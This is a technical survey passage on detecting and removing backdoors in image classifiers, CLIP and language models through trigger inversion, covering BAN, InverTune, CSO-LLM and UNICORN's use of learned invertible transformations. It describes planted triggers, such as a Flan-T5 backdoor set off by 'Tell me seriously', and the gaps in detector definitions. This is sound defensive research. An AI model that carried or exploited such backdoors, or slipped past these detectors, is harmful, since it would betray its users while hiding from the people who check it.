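1. Multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, and use gradients to choose the factors that cause the most errors on clean samples. For CIFAR-10 they may change the values by up to 30%.
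2. Find a mask of benign features with the penalised objective.
3. Run the clean samples through the disturbed network, keep only the features outside the mask and pass these to the final layer.
4. Flag the model if the errors pile up on one label.

The errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored one the disturbance tends to activate the shortcut to the target label, so the model classifies both frogs and ships as trucks. Xu and colleagues first tried the noise alone, but the results varied too much between runs, so they added the mask to strengthen the effect.

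Across three architectures, BAN classified an average of 97.22% of clean and backdoored models correctly, compared with 86.39% for BTI-DBF with the penalty. The penalized BTI-DBF was less reliable outside ResNet18, and flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models as backdoored. BAN took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, against 77 for BTI-DBF. However, BAN's detection step returns a label and a mask over neurons rather than a trigger, so a defender who wants to see what the attacker planted, or to filter incoming images for it, still needs an inversion method.

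The two papers also report different results for repair. The BTI-DBF paper reports that retraining cut the ASR of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 97.31% to 7.92%. In the *BAN* experiments, the same defence left the ASR of a blended trigger at 100%. *BAN* mixed in the noise at twice the strength, and each team was comparing a rival method with its own, so neither figure is a safe estimate of what another defender would get.

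### The same idea in image-text and language models

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP have no fixed list of labels to scan. They turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space and match each image with the closest text. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts by identifying the backdoor's target label. It computes one adversarial perturbation for all images and looks for the label whose frequency rises most. In a model with the backdoor target "mushroom", that label's share of the answers rose by about 97 percentage points, while the runner-up, "agaric", gained about 2. The method then fits an ordinary pixel mask and pattern that move an image's vector towards the target text while keeping it close to the clean image's vector. The recovered trigger need not look like the attacker's, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use it to find the neurons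 that respond to the backdoor, then train the model further to bring those neurons' activations back to normal. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for these models, the ASR on ImageNet fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. When they used the adversarial perturbation instead of the recovered trigger, the ASR was still 54.33%, so most of the reduction depended on the recovered trigger.

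In language models, the search is over words, and many ordinary words push the answer towards a class without any backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Flan-T5, a small model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A planted backdoor makes the model answer "positive" when the prompt contains "Tell me seriously." When single words were ranked by their effect on the answer, words like "Effective" and "adept" came top, and "seriously" came 830th out of about 30,000. CSO-LLM therefore uses a hidden layer to measure how far each word shifts the features of negative reviews towards those of genuine positive reviews, and penalises words that shift them in that direction. With this penalty, "Effective" dropped to 2,354th place and "seriously" rose to second. The penalty requires the trigger's features to differ from those of the target class, whereas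 FeatureRE requires them to override those of the image's own class. The paper reports strong detection and accurate recovery of planted triggers on several classification tasks and language models.

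## Invertible transformations and triggers defined in other coordinates

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF let a neural network edit the image freely, so the defender's only description of the trigger is that network. A mask and a pattern are much easier to inspect, but they can't describe a greyscale filter when they are applied to ordinary pixel values. They could if each pixel stored its brightness separately from its colour, because the filter would then only erase the colour, and one fixed mask and pattern could do that on every image.

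An invertible transformation φ rewrites an image as another list of numbers, and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers the image exactly. An attacker or defender who overwrites some of these numbers must then apply φ⁻¹, because the inspected model accepts only pixels.

### Two fixed transformations

Take the usual brightness of a pixel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and store it with two colour differences, B − Y and R − Y. JPEG files normally use a rescaled version of these coordinates. Adding Y to the differences gives back blue and red, and green then follows from the formula for Y. The green pixel (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has a brightness of about 0.435 and two colour differences of about −0.235. Overwriting both differences with 0 and transforming back gives (0.435, 0.435, 0.435), exactly as the greyscale filter does. The mask is 1 for the differences and 0 for the brightness, and the pattern is 0. (Here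 the mask needs a separate value for each coordinate, whereas Neural Cleanse uses one value for all three colour channels of a pixel.)

The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves with different widths and directions. In each colour channel of a 32 by 32 image, 1,024 pixel values become 1,024 wave strengths. The sinusoidal stripes that Wang and colleagues used in *UNICORN* have a frequency of 6. If that means six waves across the picture, the mask has to cover only two strengths per channel, one for the sine wave of that width and one for the cosine wave. A mask over the pixels had to add up to about 160. The Fourier mask reproduces the trigger only approximately, because the attack adds stripes to the image, while a mask of 1 also removes any stripes of that width already there.

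The yellow square is harder to describe with waves. Painting it changes the strength of almost every wave by an amount that depends on the original values of the nine pixels it covers, so no fixed mask and pattern over the wave strengths can reproduce the change.

A defender could repeat the search in several fixed coordinate systems and catch any trigger that is simple in one of them. UNICORN also searches for φ, so it needs a transformation with adjustable weights. The transformation must also be invertible, which rules out an ordinary network layer. For example, a layer that replaces negative values with zero turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so the original value can't be recovered.

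### Coupling layers

Some networks have an exact inverse whatever their weights are. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, built one to find coordinates in which the statistics of a set of images become simple. They split the list of numbers into two parts, a and b, and change only the second:

a stays a
b becomes b + c(a)

The layer leaves a unchanged, so its inverse can compute c(a) again and subtract it. For example, if a = 2, b = 3 and c(a) = a², the layer turns (2, 3) into (2, 7), because 3 + 2² = 7. The inverse squares the 2 again and subtracts 4 from 7 to recover the 3. Squaring has no inverse, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but inverting the layer only requires computing c(a), not undoing it. The function c can therefore be any kind of neural network.

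This design is called a coupling layer. Each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. Dinh and colleagues calculated that at least three layers are needed for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four. For CIFAR-10, they split the 3,072 numbers of an image into odd and even positions, and each c was a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons.

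Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, added a scaling step, which gives what they call an affine coupling layer:

b becomes b × exp(s(a)) + r(a)

The exponential is never zero, so the inverse can always subtract r(a) and divide by exp(s(a)). If a = 2 gives a factor of 2 and a shift of 4, then b = 3 becomes 10, and (10 − 4) / 2 gives 3 again. Computing the inverse takes no more work than computing the forward direction. For images, some layers split the pixels like a checkerboard, keeping the black squares the same and changing the white ones.

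*Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) proves that a network with enough affine coupling layers, and invertible linear maps between them, can approximate practically any smooth map with a smooth inverse as closely as desired on a bounded region. The guarantee covers the average error rather than the worst-case error, and it may not carry over directly to the convolutional versions typically used for images.

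With coupling layers, one network can also replace a pair of networks. The sunset trigger DFST came from a CycleGAN, which needs one generator for each direction. *Cycle-free CycleGAN using Invertible Generator for Unsupervised Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2021) builds a generator from additive coupling layers and invertible convolutions, so the same network can run in both directions.

### Residual layers

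Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, start from the residual layer, the building block of ResNet18. It adds a correction to its input:

y = x + g(x)

The layer x + g(x) need not be invertible if g is unrestricted. For example, if g(x) = −x, every input becomes 0. Behrmann and his co-authors show that the layer has an inverse if the Lipschitz constant L of g is below 1. L is the largest factor by which g can magnify the distance between two inputs. If two inputs are 10 apart and L is 0.9, their values of g differ by at most 9, so adding those values can't make the outputs equal. To keep L below 1, they rescale the weights inside g during training.

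There is no formula for the inverse, but x can be found by repeated guessing. The first guess is y, and each new guess is y − g(previous guess). If g(x) = x/2 and x = 2, the output is y = x + g(x) = 3. The guesses are then 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, and the error halves each time. With L = 0.9, the error might shrink by only 10% per step, and reducing it by a factor of 100 could take 44 steps.

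*How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps were usually enough for a small reconstruction error, though its experiments mostly used 50 to 100. When the training loss compared reconstructions with originals, every training step needed these inner steps. A trigger search would also need them each time it updates the mask or the pattern, because each update requires an edited picture.

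Image classifiers built from such layers did about as well as ordinary ones on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their hidden layers would be invertible, at least up to the point where the classifier reduces the features to class scores, so a defender could edit those features and turn them back into an image. But the supplier chooses the architecture, and most suppliers have no reason to choose an invertible one.

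### When an exact inverse fails on a computer

A mathematically exact inverse can fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose each of eight layers multiplies b by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Two inputs that started 1 apart end up 0.00000001 apart, which is too little for single precision to distinguish at that size, so the inverse can't recover both inputs.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found the same failure in trained networks. They took Glow, a network with affine coupling layers, that had been fitted to CIFAR-10, ran images through it and back, and measured the difference. They did the same with Residual Flow, an improved version of the invertible residual network:

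| Images | Infinite error, Glow | Mean of the other errors, Glow | Mean error, Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform random noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |

Residual Flow never produced an infinite error, but on CIFAR-10 it was much less accurate than Glow. Purely additive coupling layers are also safer than affine ones, because their inverse can magnify a rounding error only up to a fixed limit.

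This matters for trigger inversion because the mask and pattern are meant to create lists of numbers that no clean image produces. In these experiments, Glow was reliable only on images like its training data, and it was unreliable on many others. A defender using such a network would have to check that edited images still map back to finite numbers, though this would be less of a concern with additive or residual layers.

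### Two networks that learn to undo each other

UNICORN uses two ordinary networks instead of either construction. P serves as φ and Q as φ⁻¹, and they are trained with a penalty when Q(P(x)) differs from x. This trains Q to undo P on the clean samples, but Q is only an approximate inverse, and nothing guarantees how it will behave on other images or on an edited list of numbers.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one such pair, a CycleGAN, to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. When they converted a new photograph to a map and back, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, even though the roof looked plain grey on the map. The network that made the map had hidden the details in it as a faint, fine-grained signal.

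The second network depended on that signal. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. For almost any map, Chu and his co-authors could also find an invisible change that made the second network produce an aerial photograph of their choice.

A trigger search with a return network this sensitive could easily find a "small" edit that fools the model, because an edit that is tiny in the new coordinates could become an arbitrary picture when mapped back. UNICORN's networks may be less sensitive, because UNICORN doesn't require P(x) to look like anything. A CycleGAN's map has to look like a real map, which has no room for the colour of every roof, so the network hides such details in it. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map so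 that the network can store these details openly.

### UNICORN's definition of a trigger

With φ and its inverse, Wang and colleagues define the trigger function as

F(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The expression in the outer brackets is the Neural Cleanse formula, applied to φ(x) instead of x. If φ is the identity, which leaves every image unchanged, φ⁻¹ is too, and the definition reduces to the pixel formula. It therefore covers patches and blended pictures. For filters, WaNet and BppAttack, Wang and colleagues name the space in which the attacker works but don't write down φ. The following three tests of the definition are derived from the formula and are not taken from *UNICORN*.

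**Fewer colours.** A colour value can be stored as its quotient and remainder after division by 8, so 183 becomes (22, 7) because 183 = 8 × 22 + 7. This transformation is invertible because every value from 0 to 255 corresponds to exactly one pair. Setting the remainder to 0 and transforming back turns 183 into 176, and doing this everywhere leaves 32 possible values per colour channel. In the quotient and remainder coordinates, this change is a plain patch that covers every remainder and no quotient.

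BppAttack rounds to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels instead of rounding down, so the pair of coordinates becomes the nearest level and the distance from it. The value 183, for example, is about 2 above its nearest level, 181, and the trigger sets that distance to 0. Dithering is harder to describe this way because a pixel's new value then depends on its neighbours, but it is still possible in principle. Dithering a picture that already uses only the 32 levels changes nothing, so one coordinate could hold the dithered picture and another a serial number for the original it came from. The trigger would replace that serial number with the one reserved for the dithered picture itself. The definition allows this, although the list of serial numbers would be far too long to write down.

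**A mirror flip.** Assume that φ is a true bijection, meaning that every image has exactly one list of new coordinates and every list belongs to exactly one image. The coordinates of F(x) are then exactly the edited ones. Consider a single coordinate with the value z:

1. Applying the trigger once turns z into (1 − m)z + mt, so its distance from t shrinks by the factor 1 − m.
2. Applying the trigger twice shrinks the distance by (1 − m)².
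3. Flipping an image twice restores the original, so the distance must be back at its old value.
4. That is possible only if the distance was 0 to begin with or if (1 − m)² = 1. With m between 0 and 1, the second condition means m = 0.
5. In both cases, the first application didn't change the coordinate either.

This holds for every coordinate, so an edit that undoes itself when repeated would have to change nothing at all. A mirror flip does change the image, and therefore no true bijection turns it into a mask and a pattern. (A mask value of 2 would work, since it reflects z to the other side of t, but masks stop at 1.)

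An attacker might not choose a mirror flip, because many classifiers are also trained on flipped images and would treat an image and its flip alike. Swapping the red and blue channels is a more plausible choice, but this simple colour filter also undoes itself, so it doesn't fit either. The argument doesn't settle the case of WaNet, because WaNet's warp mixes neighbouring pixels and blurs the image slightly, so repeating it doesn't bring back the original.

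The definition describes φ as invertible but requires only that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x for an image x, so φ need not be a bijection. It sets no condition for lists that no image produces, and editing φ(x) can produce such a list.

So let φ attach a 0 to the image, φ(x) = (x, 0), and let the return map follow two rules:

(x, 0) becomes x
(x, 1) becomes F(x)

An unedited image comes back unchanged, as the definition requires. The trigger overwrites the 0 with 1, and the return map then applies F to the image. F can be a mirror flip, a warp, a new pattern for every image or a function that replaces every image with a photograph of a truck. In each case the mask has size 1. On this reading, the definition covers every trigger in UNICORN's four classes, but only because it covers every function from images to images. A defender can't use it to decide which changes to look for until someone restricts φ.

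### Exact layers with spare coordinates

Requiring an exact inverse doesn't solve this problem if the network can have extra coordinates. The problem can still arise with only two additive coupling layers. Their input is the list (x, 0, 0), where the first 0 is a block of zeros the size of the image and the second is a single number used as a switch.

1. The first layer adds the image to the empty space, which gives (x, x, 0).
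2. The second layer subtracts switch × (F(copy) − copy) from the image. The switch is 0, so the list stays the same.
3. The trigger overwrites the switch with 1, which gives (x, x, 1).
4. Undoing the second layer adds F(x) − x to the image, which gives (F(x), x, 1).
5. Undoing the first layer changes only the copy. The defender discards the copy and the switch and keeps F(x).

Both layers are exactly invertible, and F can again be any function. The inverse doesn't produce a list that ends in zeros, but the model never receives the discarded part.

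Extra coordinates make a similar difference in a theorem from *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019). A neural ODE is a network that moves its input along a continuous path instead of through separate layers. If the input is a single number, the network can't turn every x into −x, because the paths of 1 and −1 would have to cross the path of 0, and paths can't cross. Adding a zero to the input as a second coordinate gives the paths room to go around each other. Zhang and colleagues prove that doubling the number of coordinates in this way is enough for any continuous map with a continuous inverse, and they prove a similar result for invertible residual networks.

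The extra coordinates are useful in their original setting because they let a network learn maps that it otherwise couldn't. In a trigger search, they also let the network encode an arbitrary edit that is applied by changing a single coordinate. A defender who wants the mask to be informative should therefore give the transformed image the same number of coordinates as the original.

### How the coordinates change the size of a mask

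UNICORN limits the mask to 10% of the transformed space by default, for the same reason that Neural Cleanse limits it over the pixels. But the size of a mask depends on the coordinates as well as the trigger. Take the simple reduction in colours that turns 183 into 176, on a 32 by 32 colour image:

| Coordinates | Number of coordinates | Overwritten by the trigger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient and remainder | 6,144 | 3,072 | 50% |
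| Eight binary digits for each value | 24,576 | 9,216 | 37.5% |
| Pixels and one spare coordinate | 3,073 | 1 | 0.03% |

The edited picture is the same in all three rows. The two natural descriptions exceed the 10% limit, while the artificial one easily meets it.

Removing the spare coordinates doesn't fix this. Suppose the trigger halves the brightness of every pixel, with values between 0 and 1. In pixel space, the mask is 0.5 everywhere and the pattern is black, so on a 32 by 32 image the mask adds up to 512. If φ takes the tenth root of every value, halving a pixel's value multiplies its tenth root by about 0.933, so the mask drops to about 0.067 at each position and adds up to about 69. With the hundredth root, the total is about 7, which is less than the yellow square's total of 9. Both transformations have exact inverses and keep the number of coordinates the same.

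Even when φ has an exact inverse, whether a trigger has a valid mask depends on the choice of coordinates. Raising the contrast had no valid pixel mask because it needed m = −0.5. Suppose instead that each value is measured by its signed distance d from the midpoint, and φ replaces d with 1/d, leaving 0 as it is. Stretching the contrast by 1.5 now multiplies the new coordinate by 2/3, so a mask of 1/3 with a pattern of 0 reproduces it. For example, 0.6 is 0.1 above the midpoint and has the coordinate 10. The mask reduces this to 6.67, and the inverse gives a distance of 0.15, or a value of 0.65. The mask reproduces the filter exactly, except where values leave the valid range, but nobody would have chosen these coordinates without already knowing the filter.

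"Small" is informative only if the defender restricts φ before looking at the mask. The defender could use a short list of fixed transformations, but this would miss triggers that are simple in none of them. The defender could also limit how much φ⁻¹ can magnify a change. The tenth root fails this test because moving its coordinate from 1 to 0.933 moves the pixel from 1 to 0.5, about 7.5 times as far. With the hundredth root, the factor is about 72.

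Residual layers have such a limit. Behrmann and colleagues show that the inverse of one layer magnifies distances by at most 1/(1 − L), which is a factor of 2 when L = 0.5. Ten such layers together could still magnify distances by up to 1,024, so the limit has to apply to the whole network. If the total factor is at most K, an edit changes the picture by at most K times the change in the new coordinates. A tiny edit could then no longer paint a truck over the picture, but it could still produce an adversarial example, because that takes only a small change to the pixels.

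### What exact invertibility would add to a search

The first benefit of an exact inverse would be a clean baseline. An empty mask would leave the image unchanged, so any change of label would have to come from the edit. With UNICORN's pair of networks, the classifier receives Q(P(x)) instead of x when the mask is empty. The difference has to stay below a limit, 0.01 by default, but classifiers can be sensitive to small errors, and the networks might learn an error that favours the target label. Part of the "trigger" would then be in the networks rather than in the mask and the pattern.

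An exact inverse would also hold for images outside the clean samples. A coupling layer can be inverted on any image, up to rounding error, whereas a defender with 100 photographs can check an approximate inverse only on those and perhaps a few more.

A true bijection φ would also make the recovered trigger easier to use for screening inputs, because the coordinates of a triggered image would be exactly the edited ones. A defender could transform each incoming picture and check whether the coordinates where the mask is 1 match the pattern. With an approximate inverse, P may not map the edited picture back to the edited coordinates, so the check could fail. Even an exact check would produce false alarms for some triggers, such as the greyscale filter, for which it would flag every genuine black-and-white photograph.

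It is doubtful that exactness would make the recovered trigger much more faithful. Wang and colleagues varied the limit on the reconstruction error and measured how closely the internal features produced by the recovered trigger matched those of the planted one, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction:

| Trigger | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
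| Patch | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1977 filter | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A loose limit makes the result slightly worse, but halving the default changes almost nothing. This suggests that reconstruction error isn't what keeps the filter at 0.72. However, the experiment didn't include a network with an exact inverse, and such a network would also differ from UNICORN's in which kinds of edits it learns easily.

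Exactness wouldn't prevent substitute triggers either. In principle, one coordinate of φ could encode how strongly a clean model favours "truck", and the others could encode the rest of the picture. Overwriting that coordinate would make the clean model classify frogs and ships as trucks. The result of Teshima and colleagues suggests that coupling layers are flexible enough to approximate such coordinates. The search would still need another way to tell planted triggers from natural ones, such as FeatureRE's constraints on internal features.

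A brief literature search found no trigger-inversion method that uses an exactly invertible network to transform the image, but the search was too limited to show that none exists.

Despite its similar name, the defence in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) masks the channels of the inspected model, not the coordinates of an image. The ordinary mask switches off channels that the backdoor needs, and its "inverse" switches off channels that clean images need. A second set of numbers marks shared channels, which both masks leave on, so the two masks are not exact opposites.

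The method constructs triggers along the way by adding a separate perturbation to each clean image directly in pixel space. It looks for a perturbation that changes the full model's prediction and produces the same new prediction when only the shared and backdoor channels are active. It then adjusts the mask until the pruned model classifies the perturbed images correctly again. "Invertible" here means that the mask has a counterpart with the opposite function. The method doesn't use a φ that maps an image into other coordinates and back.

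## UNICORN: learning the transformation and the trigger together

UNICORN's definition of a trigger covers every function from images to images unless the transformation φ is restricted. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace φ and its inverse with two neural networks and require the recovered trigger to stay within four numerical limits. The search trains both networks while looking for the mask and the pattern.

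### What the search adjusts

The two networks, P for φ and Q for its inverse, are U-Nets of identical design. The trigger function is

F(x) = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t)

Q has to return a picture, and the two networks have the same shape, so P(x) must contain as many numbers as x, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues justify using neural networks by citing a theorem that large enough networks can approximate practically any function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on 100 photographs will find the right one.

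For each candidate label c, the search minimises the cross-entropy ℓ(M(F(x)), c) over the clean samples. It adjusts the weights of P and Q, the mask m, the pattern t and a second mask, m′, over the internal features. The result has to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Q(P(x)) is close to x | Difference below 0.01 |
| The mask m is small | At most 10% of the transformed space |
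| F(x) looks like x | Structural similarity above 0.85 |
| The trigger's features decide the output | Disentanglement loss below 0.5 |

### The limits on reconstruction and mask size

Only the first limit makes Q an inverse of P. The paper doesn't specify how it measures the difference. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean absolute error of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, while a mean squared error of 0.01 would allow typical errors of about 25 levels.

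In either case, Q is only an approximate inverse, and the limit applies only to clean images. During the search, Q also receives lists edited by the mask and pattern. For those lists, training rewards Q for producing an image that the model labels "truck", whether or not P would turn that image back into the same list. Q therefore learns to copy the clean image when the list is unedited and to make a triggered image when it is edited.

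That comes close to the switch that made the definition cover every possible trigger. The search doesn't need a spare coordinate for it, because P can free one of its 3,072 coordinates, which could then control when Q applies an arbitrary edit. Even if Q got one colour value completely wrong as a result, the mean absolute error would rise by only about 0.0003. There is no evidence that trained networks do this, but the first two limits don't rule it out.

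### Structural similarity

The third limit uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. It compares small windows at the same position in both pictures. Write μ and μ′ for the mean brightness of the two windows, v and v′ for the variances of their pixel values, and k for the covariance, which is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. The score for one window is

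(2μμ′ + a)(2k + b) / ((μ² + μ′² + a)(v + v′ + b))

where a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical windows, and the SSIM of two pictures is the average over all windows.

Three examples, calculated from the formula with the usual constants, show what a limit of 0.85 allows:

- The pale tint 0.7x + 0.27 scores about 0.92 in a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This tint changes every pixel and needed a large mask in pixel space, but it passes here.
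- The yellow square in the corner overlaps 64 of the 1,024 windows if each window is 11 by 11 pixels. Even if all 64 scored 0, the average would be about 0.94.
- Random changes of 8 brightness levels up or down at every pixel score about 0.99 in a window like the one used for the tint. They score much lower in smooth areas such as a clear sky.

SSIM therefore suits a search for filters and small patches better than a count of changed pixels would. It also stops the search from replacing the frog with a truck. When Wang and colleagues removed the SSIM limit, the recovered triggers made the picture's main content hard to recognise. But adversarial examples often change pixels by only a few levels, so many of them would stay within the limit.

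### The disentanglement loss

The fourth limit has to separate a planted trigger from an adversarial example. Cut the model into h and g as before, so that M(x) = g(h(x)), and let m′ mark up to 10% of the internal features. In the ResNet18 layer with 8,192 activations, that is about 819. The search then combines two images:

1. Apply the current trigger to one image, say a frog, and keep only the features under m′.
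2. Take a different clean image, say a ship, and keep only the features outside m′.
3. Put the two parts together, pass them through g and compute the cross-entropy for "truck".

The loss is this cross-entropy plus the size of m′. To meet the limit of 0.5, the cross-entropy must correspond to a probability of about 61% for "truck". In the earlier example with three neurons, the third activation from the triggered frog and the other two from the ship gave a "truck" score of 10.9, so that model would pass. (The paper's final statement of the problem takes the second part from the clean version of the same image, not from a different one.)

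Before building the search, Wang and colleagues checked the idea on a ResNet18 model with a patch backdoor. They kept the trigger's part of the features and replaced the rest with features from 100 random clean images. The model still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. They also considered other known signs of a backdoor, such as unusual connections between distant layers, but these took 373 seconds to compute for one model, versus 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement loss. Only the disentanglement loss was fast enough to compute at every step of the search.

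FeatureRE has a similar condition but also requires the masked activations to be nearly the same on every image. The formulas in *UNICORN* have no such requirement. However, *BAN* lists a bound of this kind among UNICORN's settings, so the released code may include one.

A clean model can also meet the fourth limit. It recognises trucks by some of its features, and if a tenth of the layer is enough to outweigh the rest, an edit that activates those features will pass. The limit makes such edits harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

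### Weights that switch on and off

Gradient descent can't enforce limits directly, so the search turns them into penalties and minimises

ℓ(M(F(x)), c) + w₁ × reconstruction error + w₂ × |m| − w₃ × SSIM + w₄ × disentanglement loss

The weight on a violated limit is 200 for reconstruction, 10 for the mask, 10 for SSIM and 1 for disentanglement. It drops to 0 once the limit is met.

If the reconstruction error is 0.02, the penalty is 200 × 0.02 = 4. This is larger than the cross-entropy of about 2.3 for a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes, so the search mostly reduces the reconstruction error. When the error falls to 0.009, the penalty disappears and the search goes back to reducing the cross-entropy for the candidate label. If that pushes the error back above 0.01, the penalty returns. With several penalties switching this way, the search could easily become unstable,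 but the losses that Wang and colleagues plot for one model with a filter backdoor fall smoothly.

The limit on mask size has no weight once the mask covers less than 10% of the space, so nothing pushes the search to shrink it further. Neural Cleanse always favors smaller masks and treats an unusually small one as evidence of a backdoor. UNICORN can't use mask size in the same way, so it flags a model if the recovered trigger for any label has an ASR-Inv above 90%.

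This rule is simpler than the anomaly index and doesn't depend on the other labels being clean, so it could also work on a model with backdoors for most of its classes. But it relies entirely on the four limits. If they are loose enough for some label of a clean model to reach 90%, the rule gives a false alarm. False alarms also become more likely as the number of classes grows. If each label of a clean model had a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a scan of ten labels would wrongly flag about 5% of clean models, and a scan of 200 labels about 63%.

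### Results in the original tests

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN with eight attacks on eight network architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which makes 88 combinations. The table shows ASR-Inv for the true target label:

| Class of trigger | Average ASR-Inv | Lowest ASR-Inv |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel (patch, blended picture, stripes) | 96.37% | 85.50%, stripes on DenseNet169 |
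| Signal (three filters) | 96.55% | 91.41%, Moon filter on EfficientNetB0 |
| Feature (WaNet) | 95.55% | 84.45%, Wide-ResNet34 |
| Numerical (BppAttack) | 93.92% | 82.29%, MobileNetV2 |

The paper's overall figure of 95.60% averages these four numbers, so WaNet counts as much as the three filters together. UNICORN reached 94.57% to 99.95% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models, where the pixel-space methods reached 49% to 74% on filters, WaNet and BppAttack.

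Five of the 88 results are below 90%, so UNICORN's rule would not flag a model based on any of those five triggers. Two of the five are for WaNet and one is for BppAttack. The other two are for the blended picture and the stripes on DenseNet169, although pixel-space triggers should be the easy case, since P and Q only need to leave the image unchanged.

For patches, the recovered trigger also looked like the planted one. On an ImageNet model, both were yellow and in the top right corner. For WaNet, BppAttack and the filters, the recovered triggers changed the whole picture, but they didn't always match the originals. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the backdoors, because a model often responds to triggers that are only similar to the planted one.

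In the detection test that also included the four older methods, UNICORN had these results:

| Trigger | Backdoored models flagged, of 20 | Clean models flagged, of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 | 1 | 95.0% |
| 1977 filter | 20 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 18 | 1 | 92.5% |

On patches, UNICORN only matches Neural Cleanse and does slightly worse than K-arm, which made no errors. It does far better on the filter than the four older methods in the comparison, none of which flagged more than 5 of those 20 models.

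The evidence on false alarms is limited. Each of the five methods compared flagged the same number of clean models in all three tests, so the tests probably used the same 20 clean models. One false alarm among 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 25%.

The detection test also left out BppAttack. Its recovered trigger worked on 99.33% of new images on ResNet18, but that figure is only for the label the attacker chose. If the search also reached 99% for "frog" and "ship", the defender couldn't tell which label the attacker had chosen, or whether anyone had attacked the model.

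Wang and colleagues also tried UNICORN on encoders, networks that turn images into features and that other people build classifiers on. An encoder has no labels, so the search used one reference image per target class and moved the features of edited images towards those of the reference. In classifiers built on an encoder with a white-square backdoor, the recovered triggers worked on an average of 97.01% of images, compared with 97.87% for the planted trigger. The test covered three target classes and only one trigger, in pixel space, so it doesn't show whether the learned transformation would help with encoders that have a filter or warp backdoor.

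On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 model, UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing this time by using the K-arm scheduler to stop the search early for unpromising labels, and by doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision.

### Which part does the work

UNICORN adds a learned transformation and a disentanglement loss to the older search. To measure how much the loss contributes, Wang and colleagues removed it and repeated all eight attacks on EfficientNetB0. The average ASR-Inv fell from 94.25% to about 65%. Even the patch trigger fell from 98.95% to 68.08%, although Neural Cleanse, which uses no transformation, reached 92.40% for patches on ResNet18.

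Removing a requirement made the result worse, which is odd because a search with fewer limits has more triggers to choose from and should reach the candidate label on its own images at least as often. The most likely explanation is overfitting, since two U-Nets can learn an edit that works on 100 particular photographs and fails on others. The disentanglement loss makes overfitting harder because it also tests the trigger's features in combination with the features of other images. Wang and colleagues don't report success rates on the images used in the search, which would show whether this explanation is right.

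The opposite experiment keeps the pixel formula and adds the disentanglement loss to it. Together, the two experiments give the following ASR-Inv values for the 1977 filter:

| Search | Without disentanglement | With disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and pattern over pixels (Neural Cleanse) | 63.63% (ResNet18) | 70.35% (ResNet18) |
| Learned transformation (UNICORN) | 63.20% (EfficientNetB0) | 92.42% (EfficientNetB0), 96.54% (ResNet18) |

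UNICORN needs both the learned transformation and the loss. The transformation without the loss does no better than Neural Cleanse, and adding the loss to the pixel search helps only a little. The rows use different architectures, so they can't be compared exactly, but a jump of nearly 30 points within one architecture is hard to explain any other way.

The experiments don't show that the trigger has to be represented as a mask and a pattern in a transformed space. One U-Net that edits the image directly, trained with the disentanglement loss, might do just as well. FeatureRE is close to that design, and in the same group's tests its accuracy on patches, filters and WaNet differed from UNICORN's by at most two models out of 40. UNICORN adds a description of the trigger that the defender could in principle inspect, but the mask and pattern mean little unless the defender knows what P and Q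 do.

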